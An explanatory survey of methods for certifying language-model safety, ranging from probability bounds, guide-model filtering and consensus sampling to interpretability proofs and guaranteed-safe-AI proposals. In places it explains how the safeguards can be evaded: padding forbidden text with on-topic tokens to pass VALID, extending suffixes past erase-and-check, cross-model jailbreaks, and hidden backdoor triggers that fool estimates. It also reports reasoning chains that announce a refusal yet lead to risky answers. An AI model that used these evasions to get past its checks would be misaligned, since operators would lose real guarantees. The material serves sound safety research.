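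Wadhwa and colleagues criticize the method because it bounds the probability only from below, so it can prove a prompt risky but never safe. They wrote their own version and tested it on 50 prompts per task with two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. It proved 12 code prompts risky for Qwen and 13 for Gemma, compared with 19 and 18 for BEAVER. In the toxicity task it proved 6 and 20 risky, compared with 8 and 47. It made 1.1 to 1.8 times as many model calls as BEAVER because it runs the model on up to ten continuations to score them. But "risky" in this test means that more than 10 percent of responses are forbidden, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events.

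Lower bounds work better when a few responses account for most of the forbidden probability, as with text that a model has memorized. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave models the start of a passage and computed a lower bound on the probability of a continuation that differed from the original by at most a few tokens. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000, changing two tokens gives more than a trillion near copies. Their search keeps the 20 most probable partial responses at each step, extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens, and ends with up to 800 continuations and their exact probabilities. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B reproduced the exact text with probability 0.143. Adding two near copies raised the total to 0.358.

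The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. According to Cooper and colleagues, reliably estimating a probability near 0.001 would take about 100,000 samples. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) applied the method to *The Da Vinci Code* and found some memorized text that 100,000 samples might not have produced. Finding nothing would not prove that the text is absent, because the search discards most of the tree.

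### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and this chain can run to thousands of tokens, too many for a tree to cover. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sample a chain, treat it as part of the prompt, and bound the probability that the model then gives a forbidden answer. The bounds are certain for that chain, but conclusions about the model also depend on which chains were sampled.

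They used this to test whether a harmless chain means a harmless answer, since people often judge a reasoning model by reading its chain. They drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task from two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. In the toxicity task, the first model produced 103 chains containing a decision to refuse, and 6 of them led to answers that BEAVER proved risky. For the second model, 9 of 301 did. In the code task, the chain often contained a draft the oracle accepted, but the answer was still risky after 11 of 49 such chains for the first model and 80 of 164 for the second.

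In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line and the answer went on to include it, so these code results don't show that the models departed from their drafts. An oracle that accepts an unfinished draft is a poor test of what the model will write.

The refusals also show how hard it is to prove that a model won't give a bad response. BEAVER could prove an answer safe after only 45 of the first model's 103 refusing chains and one of the second model's 301. Most of these cases remained unresolved, even though the chain indicated a refusal, because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance.

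### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A tester can cover more than one prompt by drawing prompts at random and making a statistical claim about the rest. *Lumos* (2025) describes earlier certificates based on checking the system's response to each sampled prompt and calculating a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of good responses. Wadhwa and colleagues replace the single response with BEAVER's verdict, which covers the whole distribution of responses to that prompt, so only the choice of prompts is left to chance.

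Each distribution combines a few dozen basic requests with 100 to 200 sets of adversarial instructions per request. For each model, at least 42 percent of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky, with 95 percent confidence. In the code task, the figure is at least 27 percent for each model, and at least 46 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. The toxicity results vary more, from at least 14 percent for Qwen3-4B to at least 90 percent for Gemma-3-12B.

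These lower limits are valid because BEAVER counts open prompts as not risky, which can only make the estimated share of risky prompts too low. The upper ends of the same intervals are not valid upper limits, since some open prompts may be risky. A valid upper limit has to count every open prompt as risky. For Qwen3-4B in the code task, BEAVER proved only 54 of the 300 prompts safe, so the upper limit would be about 86 percent.

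The code distribution contains only 4,096 prompts. At the average speed that Wadhwa and colleagues report, BEAVER could check all of them in about five and a half hours, but an attacker could still write prompts outside this set.

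## Bounding the probability for every prompt with a second model

One way to get a guarantee for every prompt is to add a second model that never receives the prompt, and to deliver a response only if the second model also assigns it a high enough probability.

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) calls this domain certification. The method is meant for services with a narrow subject, such as a health chatbot that someone tries to use for advice on tax fraud. The operator trains a small guide model only on text about the permitted subject. A large model writes the responses, but a response passes only if its probability under the large model is not too far above its probability under the guide. The guarantee covers the large model combined with this check, not the large model alone.

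### The VALID algorithm

The algorithm is called VALID, and it adapts a method that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023 to prevent copyright violations. Let L(y | x) be the probability that the large model gives response y to prompt x, and G(y) the guide's probability for the same response with no prompt. N is the number of tokens in y. The operator chooses a strictness k and a maximum number of tries T (in this section, T is not the temperature). VALID then works as follows:

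1. Sample a response y from the large model.
2. Deliver y if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y).
3. Otherwise sample again. After T failures, send a fixed refusal.

The test allows a ratio of up to 2^k per token, averaged over the response. The limit on the total ratio has to grow with length because even permitted responses are less likely under the guide, and the gap multiplies with every token. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the large model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives 0.05 to each token of a medical answer and 0.01 to each token of an unrelated one, so the ratios are 2 and 10 per token. After 20 tokens, the medical answer has a total ratio of about a million. An unrelated answer of three tokens has a total ratio of only 1,000, so no fixed limit on the total could accept the first and reject the second. A limit of 3 per token accepts the medical answer and rejects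 the unrelated one, whatever their lengths.

### How the prompt drops out of the bound

Let M(y | x) be the probability that the whole system delivers y. Let a be 1 if y passes the test after prompt x, and 0 if it does not. The system delivers y on try t if all earlier tries failed, the large model now produces y, and y passes:

M(y | x) = Σₜ P(the first t − 1 tries failed) · L(y | x) · a

The sum runs from t = 1 to T. The probability that the earlier tries failed is at most 1, so

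M(y | x) ≤ T · L(y | x) · a

If y fails the test, a is 0 and the right-hand side is 0. If y passes, the test itself guarantees that L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). In both cases,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The right-hand side no longer depends on the prompt. The prompt affected the bound only through L(y | x), which the test replaces with a number that depends only on the response. The proof assumes nothing about how the large model works, so the bound holds for prompts of any length, including ones attackers haven't invented yet.

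Take a forbidden response of 20 tokens to which the guide gives a probability of 0.01 per token. With an allowed ratio of 3 per token and one try, the system delivers it with a probability of at most (3 × 0.01)²⁰ = 0.03²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻³¹. Here is what happens as different prompts make the large model more or less likely to write it:

| Large model's probability per token | Ratio to the guide | Test | Probability that the system delivers it |
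|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | fails | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | fails | 0 |
| 0.03 | 3 | passes | 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.01 | 1 | passes | 10⁻⁴⁰ |

A prompt that makes the large model almost certain to write the response doesn't help an attacker, because the response then fails the test. The attacker does best with a prompt that makes the response just unlikely enough to pass.

Under greedy decoding, the large model gives one response with probability 1, so that response passes the test if 2^(kN) · G(y) is at least 1. Any response for which this value is below 1 therefore has a probability of exactly zero after every prompt. The operator has to use the probability of 1 in the test rather than the softmax probabilities, which no longer describe how the system picks its tokens.

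### From one response to a whole topic

A bound of 10⁻³¹ on one response is weak evidence that the model will avoid a topic, because nearly every particular long response is very unlikely and a topic contains an enormous number of them. With the same settings, even a permitted medical answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.05 under the guide, has a bound of 0.15²⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Let B_N be the set of forbidden responses with N tokens, and G(B_N) the guide's total probability for them. Adding up the bounds gives

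Qₓ(B_N) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(B_N)

This also holds for every prompt and is the kind of statement an operator wants. But in the example, 2^(kN) is about 3.5 billion, so to keep the total probability of a forbidden response below one in a million, the guide would have to give all forbidden 20-token responses a combined probability of less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Training the guide only on permitted text should make that combined probability small, but nobody knows how small.

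The guide receives no prompt, so it has a single distribution of responses, and the methods for one prompt apply to it. But they are nowhere near precise enough to establish the required bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 10¹⁶ samples from the guide, none of them forbidden, and a reliable way to label them. BEAVER leaves far more than 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the probability unresolved.

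Attackers can also exploit the gap between a response and a topic. Suppose a prompt makes the large model write the forbidden 20 tokens with near certainty, followed by ordinary medical text. The forbidden part has a ratio of 100 per token, or 10⁴⁰ in total, far above the limit. But if the test allows a ratio of 3 per token over the whole response and each medical token has a ratio of only 2, each medical token reduces the excess. After 173 of them, the whole response passes, and the system would deliver the forbidden text almost every time. The bound on each complete response still holds, because the medical text varies between samples and each complete response remains extremely unlikely.

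An operator could prevent this by capping the total ratio at a fixed number C, whatever the response's length. The total probability of all forbidden responses would then be at most C · T · G(B). But with a cap of 3.5 billion, a good medical answer with a ratio of 2 per token would fail once it reached 32 tokens.

Emde and colleagues give the sum over a forbidden set but do not try to compute it, because the set grows exponentially with response length and nobody can describe it precisely. Their domain certificate instead uses the highest bound for any single forbidden response. They cannot compute that maximum over the full set either, so they compute it over a finite dataset of responses from outside the permitted subject. The resulting certificate holds for every prompt, but only for the responses in the dataset.

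The paper gives the example of a service that answers ten requests a second and can tolerate one response per year from such a dataset. It recommends a certificate of about 10⁻⁹, which is about right if the dataset contains one response. If it contains 10,000, each with a probability at the limit, the certificate would allow up to 10,000 times as many failures.

### Results in three domains

The experiments used guides much smaller than the models they restrict:

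| Permitted subject | Large model | Guide's parameters | Source of forbidden responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 34 million | film reviews, a Bible and other text |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 109 million | the same, plus news on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 184 million | general-knowledge questions and answers |

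Emde and colleagues first set k so that the test rejected 10 percent of permitted responses. In all three domains, 95 percent of the out-of-domain responses then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. They also compared each bound with the probability that the unrestricted large model would give the same response after an ordinary prompt. In the medical domain, the bound was at least two million times lower than this probability for 99 percent of the responses, and the median was about 10²⁴ times lower. This comparison is more informative than the bounds alone because long responses are already unlikely without the restriction.

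The medical test works best as a classifier at k = 5.35, where it rejects 99 percent of out-of-domain responses and 1 percent of permitted ones. This setting allows a ratio of about 41 per token, so a response has a bound below 1 only if the guide gives its tokens a typical probability below 2.4 percent. It also makes padding easier, since the example with 20 forbidden tokens would need only six tokens of medical text instead of 173. A smaller k gives tighter bounds but rejects more permitted responses.

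Emde and colleagues measured how the restriction affects performance on PubMedQA, a set of 1,000 research questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe. They counted a question as correct if the large model chose the right option and the dataset's own written answer passed the test. The unrestricted model scored 73.4 percent. The score fell to 66.7 percent with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ on the out-of-domain dataset, and to 47.7 percent with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. These scores reflect how often the system would block a good answer, but they don't measure the quality of the answers it generates.

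Results were much worse on medical and biological questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark. The score was 37.1 percent with a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1 percent at 10⁻¹⁰. The subject was permitted, but the guide was trained on research questions and treated many exam answers as text from outside the domain. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on exam questions would help.

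Allowing five tries roughly halved how often good answers were rejected and made the bound only five times higher. A guide with 60 million parameters did about as well as one with 184 million by some measures, but one with 27 million did clearly worse. The operator can't use a small model for everything, though. On a toy task of sorting characters, a model about the size of the guide wrote valid sequences 60 to 67 percent of the time, compared with over 90 percent for a larger model.

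The choice of test responses also affects the certificates. In the medical domain, Emde and colleagues focused on responses of at least 10 tokens and removed ones that could also answer a medical question, such as "10 million people every year". Short responses are hard to certify because the guide's probability has few tokens over which to fall. In the news domain, some meaningless repetitive strings had the highest probabilities under both models, so they reported the 99.99th percentile as the maximum. Both choices are reasonable for estimating typical behavior, but a worst-case guarantee depends on the kinds of responses they leave out.

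### Could a general assistant have such a certificate?

The guide computes a response's probability without the prompt, so that probability can't reflect whether the response fits the question. A tax chatbot's guide gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about tax returns or how often to shower, though it is a good answer only to the first. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

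They also consider an attacker who tells the model to repeat a string to which the guide assigns a high probability and then explain how to build a bomb. They expect this to be difficult, since the attacker can't see the guide's probabilities and a guide that wasn't trained on text about bombs gives such text a very low probability. But the padding example shows that the certificate doesn't rule this attack out.

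A more basic problem is that the guide's understanding is limited, so it may give similar probabilities to two sentences with opposite meanings, such as correct and dangerous advice about a dose. Emde and colleagues say that VALID can keep a model on its subject but probably cannot make its answers on that subject follow the operator's values.

A general assistant covers many subjects, so its guide would have to learn chemistry, medicine and programming. The guide would then give a fairly high probability to harmful text that uses the same words and sentences as permitted text. Many good answers also depend on details in the prompt, such as a contract to summarize. The guide doesn't see the prompt, so it gives these answers a very low probability. The operator would have to raise k to let them pass, which loosens the bound on everything else. VALID is therefore plausible for a customer-service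 bot but unlikely to give a general assistant a useful certificate.

### Letting the safe model see the prompt

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, give the prompt to both models. Their safe model has learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text, and the aim is to stop a larger model from copying protected books. At each step, the system combines the two models' probabilities for each token v:

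P(v) is proportional to S(v)^w · L(v)^(1−w)

Here S is the safe model and L the larger one. The system chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 that is just large enough to stay within a budget. The budget limits the system's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the safe model, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the system's probability for a response and the safe model's. Steps where the two models agree use little of the budget, leaving more for later steps. The total divergence is at most K for every prompt.

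A limit K on the average log ratio is weaker than VALID's limit on each response. Suppose the safe model gives a set of forbidden responses a total probability of 10⁻³⁰ and K is 10, in natural logarithms. The system could still produce those responses about 15 percent of the time, because a few responses can have huge ratios without pushing the average above K. If each response's log ratio is instead limited to 10, the forbidden responses' total probability is at most e¹⁰ × 10⁻³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. He and colleagues show that their approach can enforce this stricter limit too.

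In tests on excerpts from 16 novels, the system removed up to 75 percent of the difference in copying between the larger model and the safe one. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and a Llama model of 70 billion, generation took about 1.1 times as long. The guarantee is relative to the safe model, so if a prompt makes the safe model produce a forbidden text, the bound for that prompt is high. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet this kind of copyright standard and still enable verbatim copying. It also points out that the standard guarantees nothing about what a user can obtain with many prompts.

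VALID and Anchored Decoding leave the operator to work out which ratio or budget corresponds to an acceptable risk. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the ratio from data. It starts with responses from a safe model and a record of which ones broke a rule, reweights the responses to estimate the risk at each possible ratio, and picks the highest ratio that keeps the risk within the operator's limit, with a margin for limited data. But this controls only the average risk over prompts like those in the data, not the risk for each prompt. The certificates in *C-SafeGen* (2026) have a different limitation, since they cover only risk as scored by a fixed guardrail model.

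### Sampling where several models agree

An operator may have several models without knowing which are safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of them are. Their algorithm picks a model at random, samples a response from it, and computes the response's probability under every model. It accepts the response with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

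If it rejects the response, it starts again, and after R rounds it declines to answer.

In each round, the probability that the algorithm delivers a particular response is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, because the denominator cancels the chance of drawing that response. Suppose one of three models has a backdoor and produces a harmful response half the time, while the other two produce it one time in a million. With s = 2, the probability that the algorithm delivers it is one in a million per round, and at most one in 100,000 over ten rounds.

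Summing this bound over any set U of unsafe responses shows that the system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Unlike VALID's certificate, this result covers a whole set of responses, and nobody has to define the set. It can therefore limit dangers that people couldn't detect by inspecting a response, such as a message hidden in an innocent-looking image.

The bound holds for every prompt, but the models' own risk depends on the prompt. Many jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on several models at once, and on those prompts even the safest models have a high risk. Small leaks can also add up over repeated requests. The main practical difficulty is that even harmless language models often assign very different probabilities to the same long response, which can keep the algorithm from answering. For example, suppose we average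 the s lowest probabilities for each response. If these averages add up to 0.001 over all responses, ten rounds of the algorithm end without an answer 99 percent of the time. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends this algorithm to track how often it accepts responses and exclude models that appear unsafe for a task.

### Certifying a filter on the prompt

An older approach, erase-and-check, certifies that a filter still recognizes harmful prompts after an attacker has added text to them. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to defend against attacks that append a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. The procedure runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any version,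 the system treats the prompt as harmful.

Suppose the filter flags a request P, and an attacker appends up to d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the procedure flags the attack whatever the added tokens are. The procedure therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful prompts under attack as the filter catches without an attack. On harmful requests from a public dataset, a filter based on Llama 2 caught 92 percent without an attack, and DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the purpose, caught 100 percent. With d = 20, the procedure accepted 97 percent of safe prompts using the Llama 2 filter and 98 percent using DistilBERT.

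If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try every subset of up to d tokens. A 30-token prompt has about 770,000 subsets of up to six tokens, and checking a prompt at that setting took 28 seconds on average, even with the small classifier.

This guarantee doesn't limit what the language model writes, and it covers only additions to a request that the filter already recognizes. An attacker can get around it by adding d + 1 tokens or rewording the request. Newer certificates also cover only small changes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) averages a detector's output over randomly altered copies of a prompt. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the certificate covers an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt, and for one based on Llama 3, an average of 6.41 within a suffix. *Towards Realistic Guarantees*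 (2025) studies a defense that randomly changes characters in the prompt. Its certificate assumes that changing enough characters of an attack string nearly always disables it. The failure rate is estimated from known attacks, so the certificate could be wrong for a new kind of attack.

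## What proposals for guaranteed safe AI could certify

The certificates described so far cover narrow rules, such as a list of strings or a permitted subject. Some researchers want to prove much broader claims, including that an AI system will not cause serious harm. What such a proof could rule out depends on whether it covers the model's weights, a single output, or the effects of outputs in the world.

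### Proofs that use an explanation of the weights

Bound propagation applies the same rules to every network, without using information about what the network has learned to do. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained networks carry out internally, can supply that information. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) used it to shorten proofs.

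Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has about 8,300 weights and one attention layer with a single head. On average, the models answer correctly on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers found that the models give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets almost 500 times as much as 45.

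Each proof consists of a program that computes a percentage from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that this percentage is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation of the model can therefore lead to a low percentage, but not to a false certificate.

The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. To show that the model answers 40 when it reads 12, 40, 7, 25, it is enough to check simpler inputs that have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number from the original, such as 12, 40, 12, 25. This leaves at most about a million cases. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations, then assume that the leftover error does as much damage as it can. These are the averages for the 151 models:

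| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together and bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two of the model's matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

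The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first. But it leaves nearly 800,000 inputs unproved, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong. A proof that a model never gives some answer would have to cover every input. The shortest proofs are even further from doing so, because they lose accuracy wherever the explanation of the model is only approximately right.

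Gross and colleagues expect this loss to be a serious obstacle in larger models. In one proof attempt, they approximated each of several matrices that the model multiplies together. The errors were small and mostly did not reinforce one another when the matrices were multiplied. But nobody could explain why, so the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude too high, and the proof guaranteed only trivial accuracy.

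There is also the cost of devising a new proof for each model and task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with a single list of features. The proof limits how far this description can drift from the real model:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the most the layer can magnify a difference, and δₗ is the error the layer adds. If every layer can triple a difference and adds an error of 0.1, εₗ grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers.

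The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes short English stories. The bound was informative for single feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, but too loose to prove anything about the whole model. Even a tight bound of this kind would apply to the model's average error on a dataset, not to its response to every prompt.

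### Estimates in place of proofs

A proof has to cover the worst case for every unexplained error. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, wants to replace proofs with estimates made by treating errors as unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to be related. It calls the reasoning behind such an estimate a heuristic argument.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if it meets three conditions. If each condition holds independently for one random prompt in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three probabilities takes about three million.

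The saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. Suppose a hidden trigger makes all three hold at once for one prompt in a billion. Each condition can still hold for one prompt in a million, but multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of a billion. ARC proposes also giving the estimating program a description of the model's structure, which would include the trigger. ARC conjectures that a short enough description always exists, but has not proved this.

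These estimates also use evidence differently from ordinary testing. Suppose a program reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1. We estimate from a rough argument that its average output is 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC's method would estimate 100/2ⁿ, because the tests cover only 100 inputs and the method doesn't assume that the others are similar. This caution is meant to guard against models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

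The results so far concern very simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies feed-forward networks with random, untrained weights. The method passes a description of typical values, including means, variances and correlations, through the network one layer at a time, much as bound propagation passes extreme values. It never runs the network on an input.

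The networks in the main experiment had four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 330,000 weights. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare events. Using as much arithmetic as N samples would take, it sometimes estimated a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent. It often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimized the code for their hardware.

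Training creates structure that these approximations miss, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not yet have a method for trained networks in general. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate. ARC plans to watch the model throughout training, because a developer could scramble the finished weights, as in the work on undetectable backdoors.

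If the plan succeeds, developers could estimate the risk of failures that never appear in testing and train the model to reduce that risk. But the estimate would rest on unproved assumptions of independence, so it wouldn't be a certificate. The researcher acknowledges that such an estimator can perform terribly when its assumptions are false.

### Proofs attached to each output

An operator can also require a proof for each output instead of a proof about the model. Let φ(x, y) be a precise rule that equals 1 if output y is acceptable for input x. The model has to supply y and a proof that φ(x, y) = 1. A small program checks the proof, and the system withholds the output if the check fails.

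Every delivered output then satisfies the rule, whatever the prompt, as with an ordinary output filter. The system tests the rule only on the current input and output, so it doesn't need to predict what the model would do with other prompts.

Requiring a proof also lets the operator enforce rules that no filter could decide alone, such as a ban on programs that delete files. A model can write a program together with a proof that the program won't delete files, and checking the proof is a routine calculation. The system rejects any program without a valid proof, including some harmless ones.

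Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, call this proof-carrying output. In one example, an authority publishes the tax rules as φ, and the model takes a set of signed documents and returns the tax due with a proof that it follows from the documents and the rules. Before anyone acts on the answer, the system records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rules, the answer, the proof and the checker's version in a log that nobody can alter. An auditor can then confirm what the system proved and when.

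Avni and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide. They exclude free-form prose, and they don't try to show that the input is genuine or that φ is the right rule. If a taxpayer submits a forged receipt, or the authority leaves an exemption out of φ, the answer can be wrong even though the proof is valid.

This approach suits code because programs already have precise meanings. Astrogator checks AI-written code for Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure servers. The user's request becomes a formal query that reads like ordinary language, so the user can confirm that it matches what they want. The verifier then works out symbolically what the code would do and compares this with the query. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83 percent of cases and identified incorrect code in 92 percent.

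When Astrogator fails to verify the remaining 17 percent of correct programs, the user loses some good code, but the certificates it does issue aren't wrong as a result. The 8 percent of incorrect programs it fails to identify would be a more serious problem if the verifier accepted them than if it reached no verdict. Astrogator also relies on a database of facts about how particular systems behave, so its certificates can be no more reliable than those facts.

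*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes that users run programs written by the most powerful networks instead of running the networks themselves. People would write a specification, and the network would write a program and a proof that the program meets it. In tests that Tegmark reported in November 2025, AI systems succeeded on 82 percent of such tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. When people had already written the program and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate was 96 percent, up from 68 percent a year earlier.

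People don't have to read long proofs themselves, because a short program can check them. Tegmark puts its length at 300 lines of Python. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of formal approaches, broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this can't replace work on the safety of general-purpose AI, since developers who gave up general-purpose systems would not be competitive. A verified program that calculates taxes, for example, doesn't offer the conversation that someone might want from a language model.

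### Proofs about effects in the world

A response can comply with every rule about its form and still lead to harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore describe a family of approaches that would prove something about consequences. They need three components:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
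- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For instance, the proof might show that, according to the world model W, the probability of a harmful event H is at most ε whatever prompt the system receives:

P_W(H | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x

This would cover every prompt and allow a small probability of H, like the bound from VALID, the method that compares a large model with a small guide. But H is an event in the world, not a set of strings. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a bolder case in their 2023 paper "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

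In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a precise enough symbolic description of the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software. They proved nothing about the landing itself, which also depended on the hardware and the Martian surface. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to 40 percent.

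Dickson also says that most advocates want to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British government-funded program described below, replied that the specification may instead limit the probability of harm. The correction is fair, and the formula above allows for such a limit. But the probability is calculated from the world model. If the model omits a way for harm to happen, the proof assigns it a probability of zero, and the true risk can be far above ε.

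A second dispute concerns how much of the world a useful model has to describe. Dickson asks what it would take to prove that a DNA sequence ordered from a synthesis machine can't harm people. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was at the limit of what researchers could do. Simulating a human body would involve about 36 trillion cells, possibly over years, since a virus may take that long to have its full effect. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's starting state, and in 2024 a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

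A reply posted with Dickson's essay says that the proposals are for something narrower, such as a synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That is much more feasible, because a program can check an order against a list of forbidden sequences, much as it can check text against a list of forbidden strings. But a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list still gets through, as an unlisted string would, and deciding which new sequences to add depends on the biology that Dickson considers too hard to model.

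Text is even harder to connect to its effects. Dickson points out that a chatbot's developer can't know whether a reader will post a response on social media, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. A true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when taken out of context. A proof that a chatbot's responses never spread misinformation would need a model of the people who might read them and a definition of misinformation that covers such cases.

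*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the researchers behind the 2024 proposal, defends the approach for AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. In the comments, a critic asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, or build a sound model of it, which would have to include every way a person might react. The critic suspected that the proposal amounts to not building such systems, or using them only for tasks whose results people can verify formally.

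Restricting the tasks would still be useful, because a system that can send only verified control settings to a power grid has far fewer ways to manipulate people than one that can send text. But the restriction proves nothing about what the model would say if it could write freely.

### A research program that changed direction

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 proposal, was the program's first director. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

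ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised program thesis from May 2026, the program's current director, Nora Ammann, says this is because AI progressed faster than the program had expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialized models, but moved the money to tools for modeling and proof. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), the program's leaders said they now expected many of the needed AI abilities to arrive without their help.

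ARIA also canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Events disproved an earlier assumption that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, according to the page. That assumption mattered because a gatekeeper can't control a model that anyone can run without it.

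The program's first large applications will be in software, where engineers can write exact specifications and the code they verify is already a formal object. The program still aims to model physical systems such as power grids, and this change doesn't show that proofs about the physical world are impossible.

### What cheap proofs change

Dickson argued in 2024 that AI was unlikely to help much with formal models of the world until it was too late. AI has already transformed the search for proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal model had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A mathematician who had been working on the same task wrote a blog post titled "Anthropic has beaten me to it" (Xena's *FLT*, 2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line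 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI.

Confirming that this enormous proof was correct took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people successfully compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

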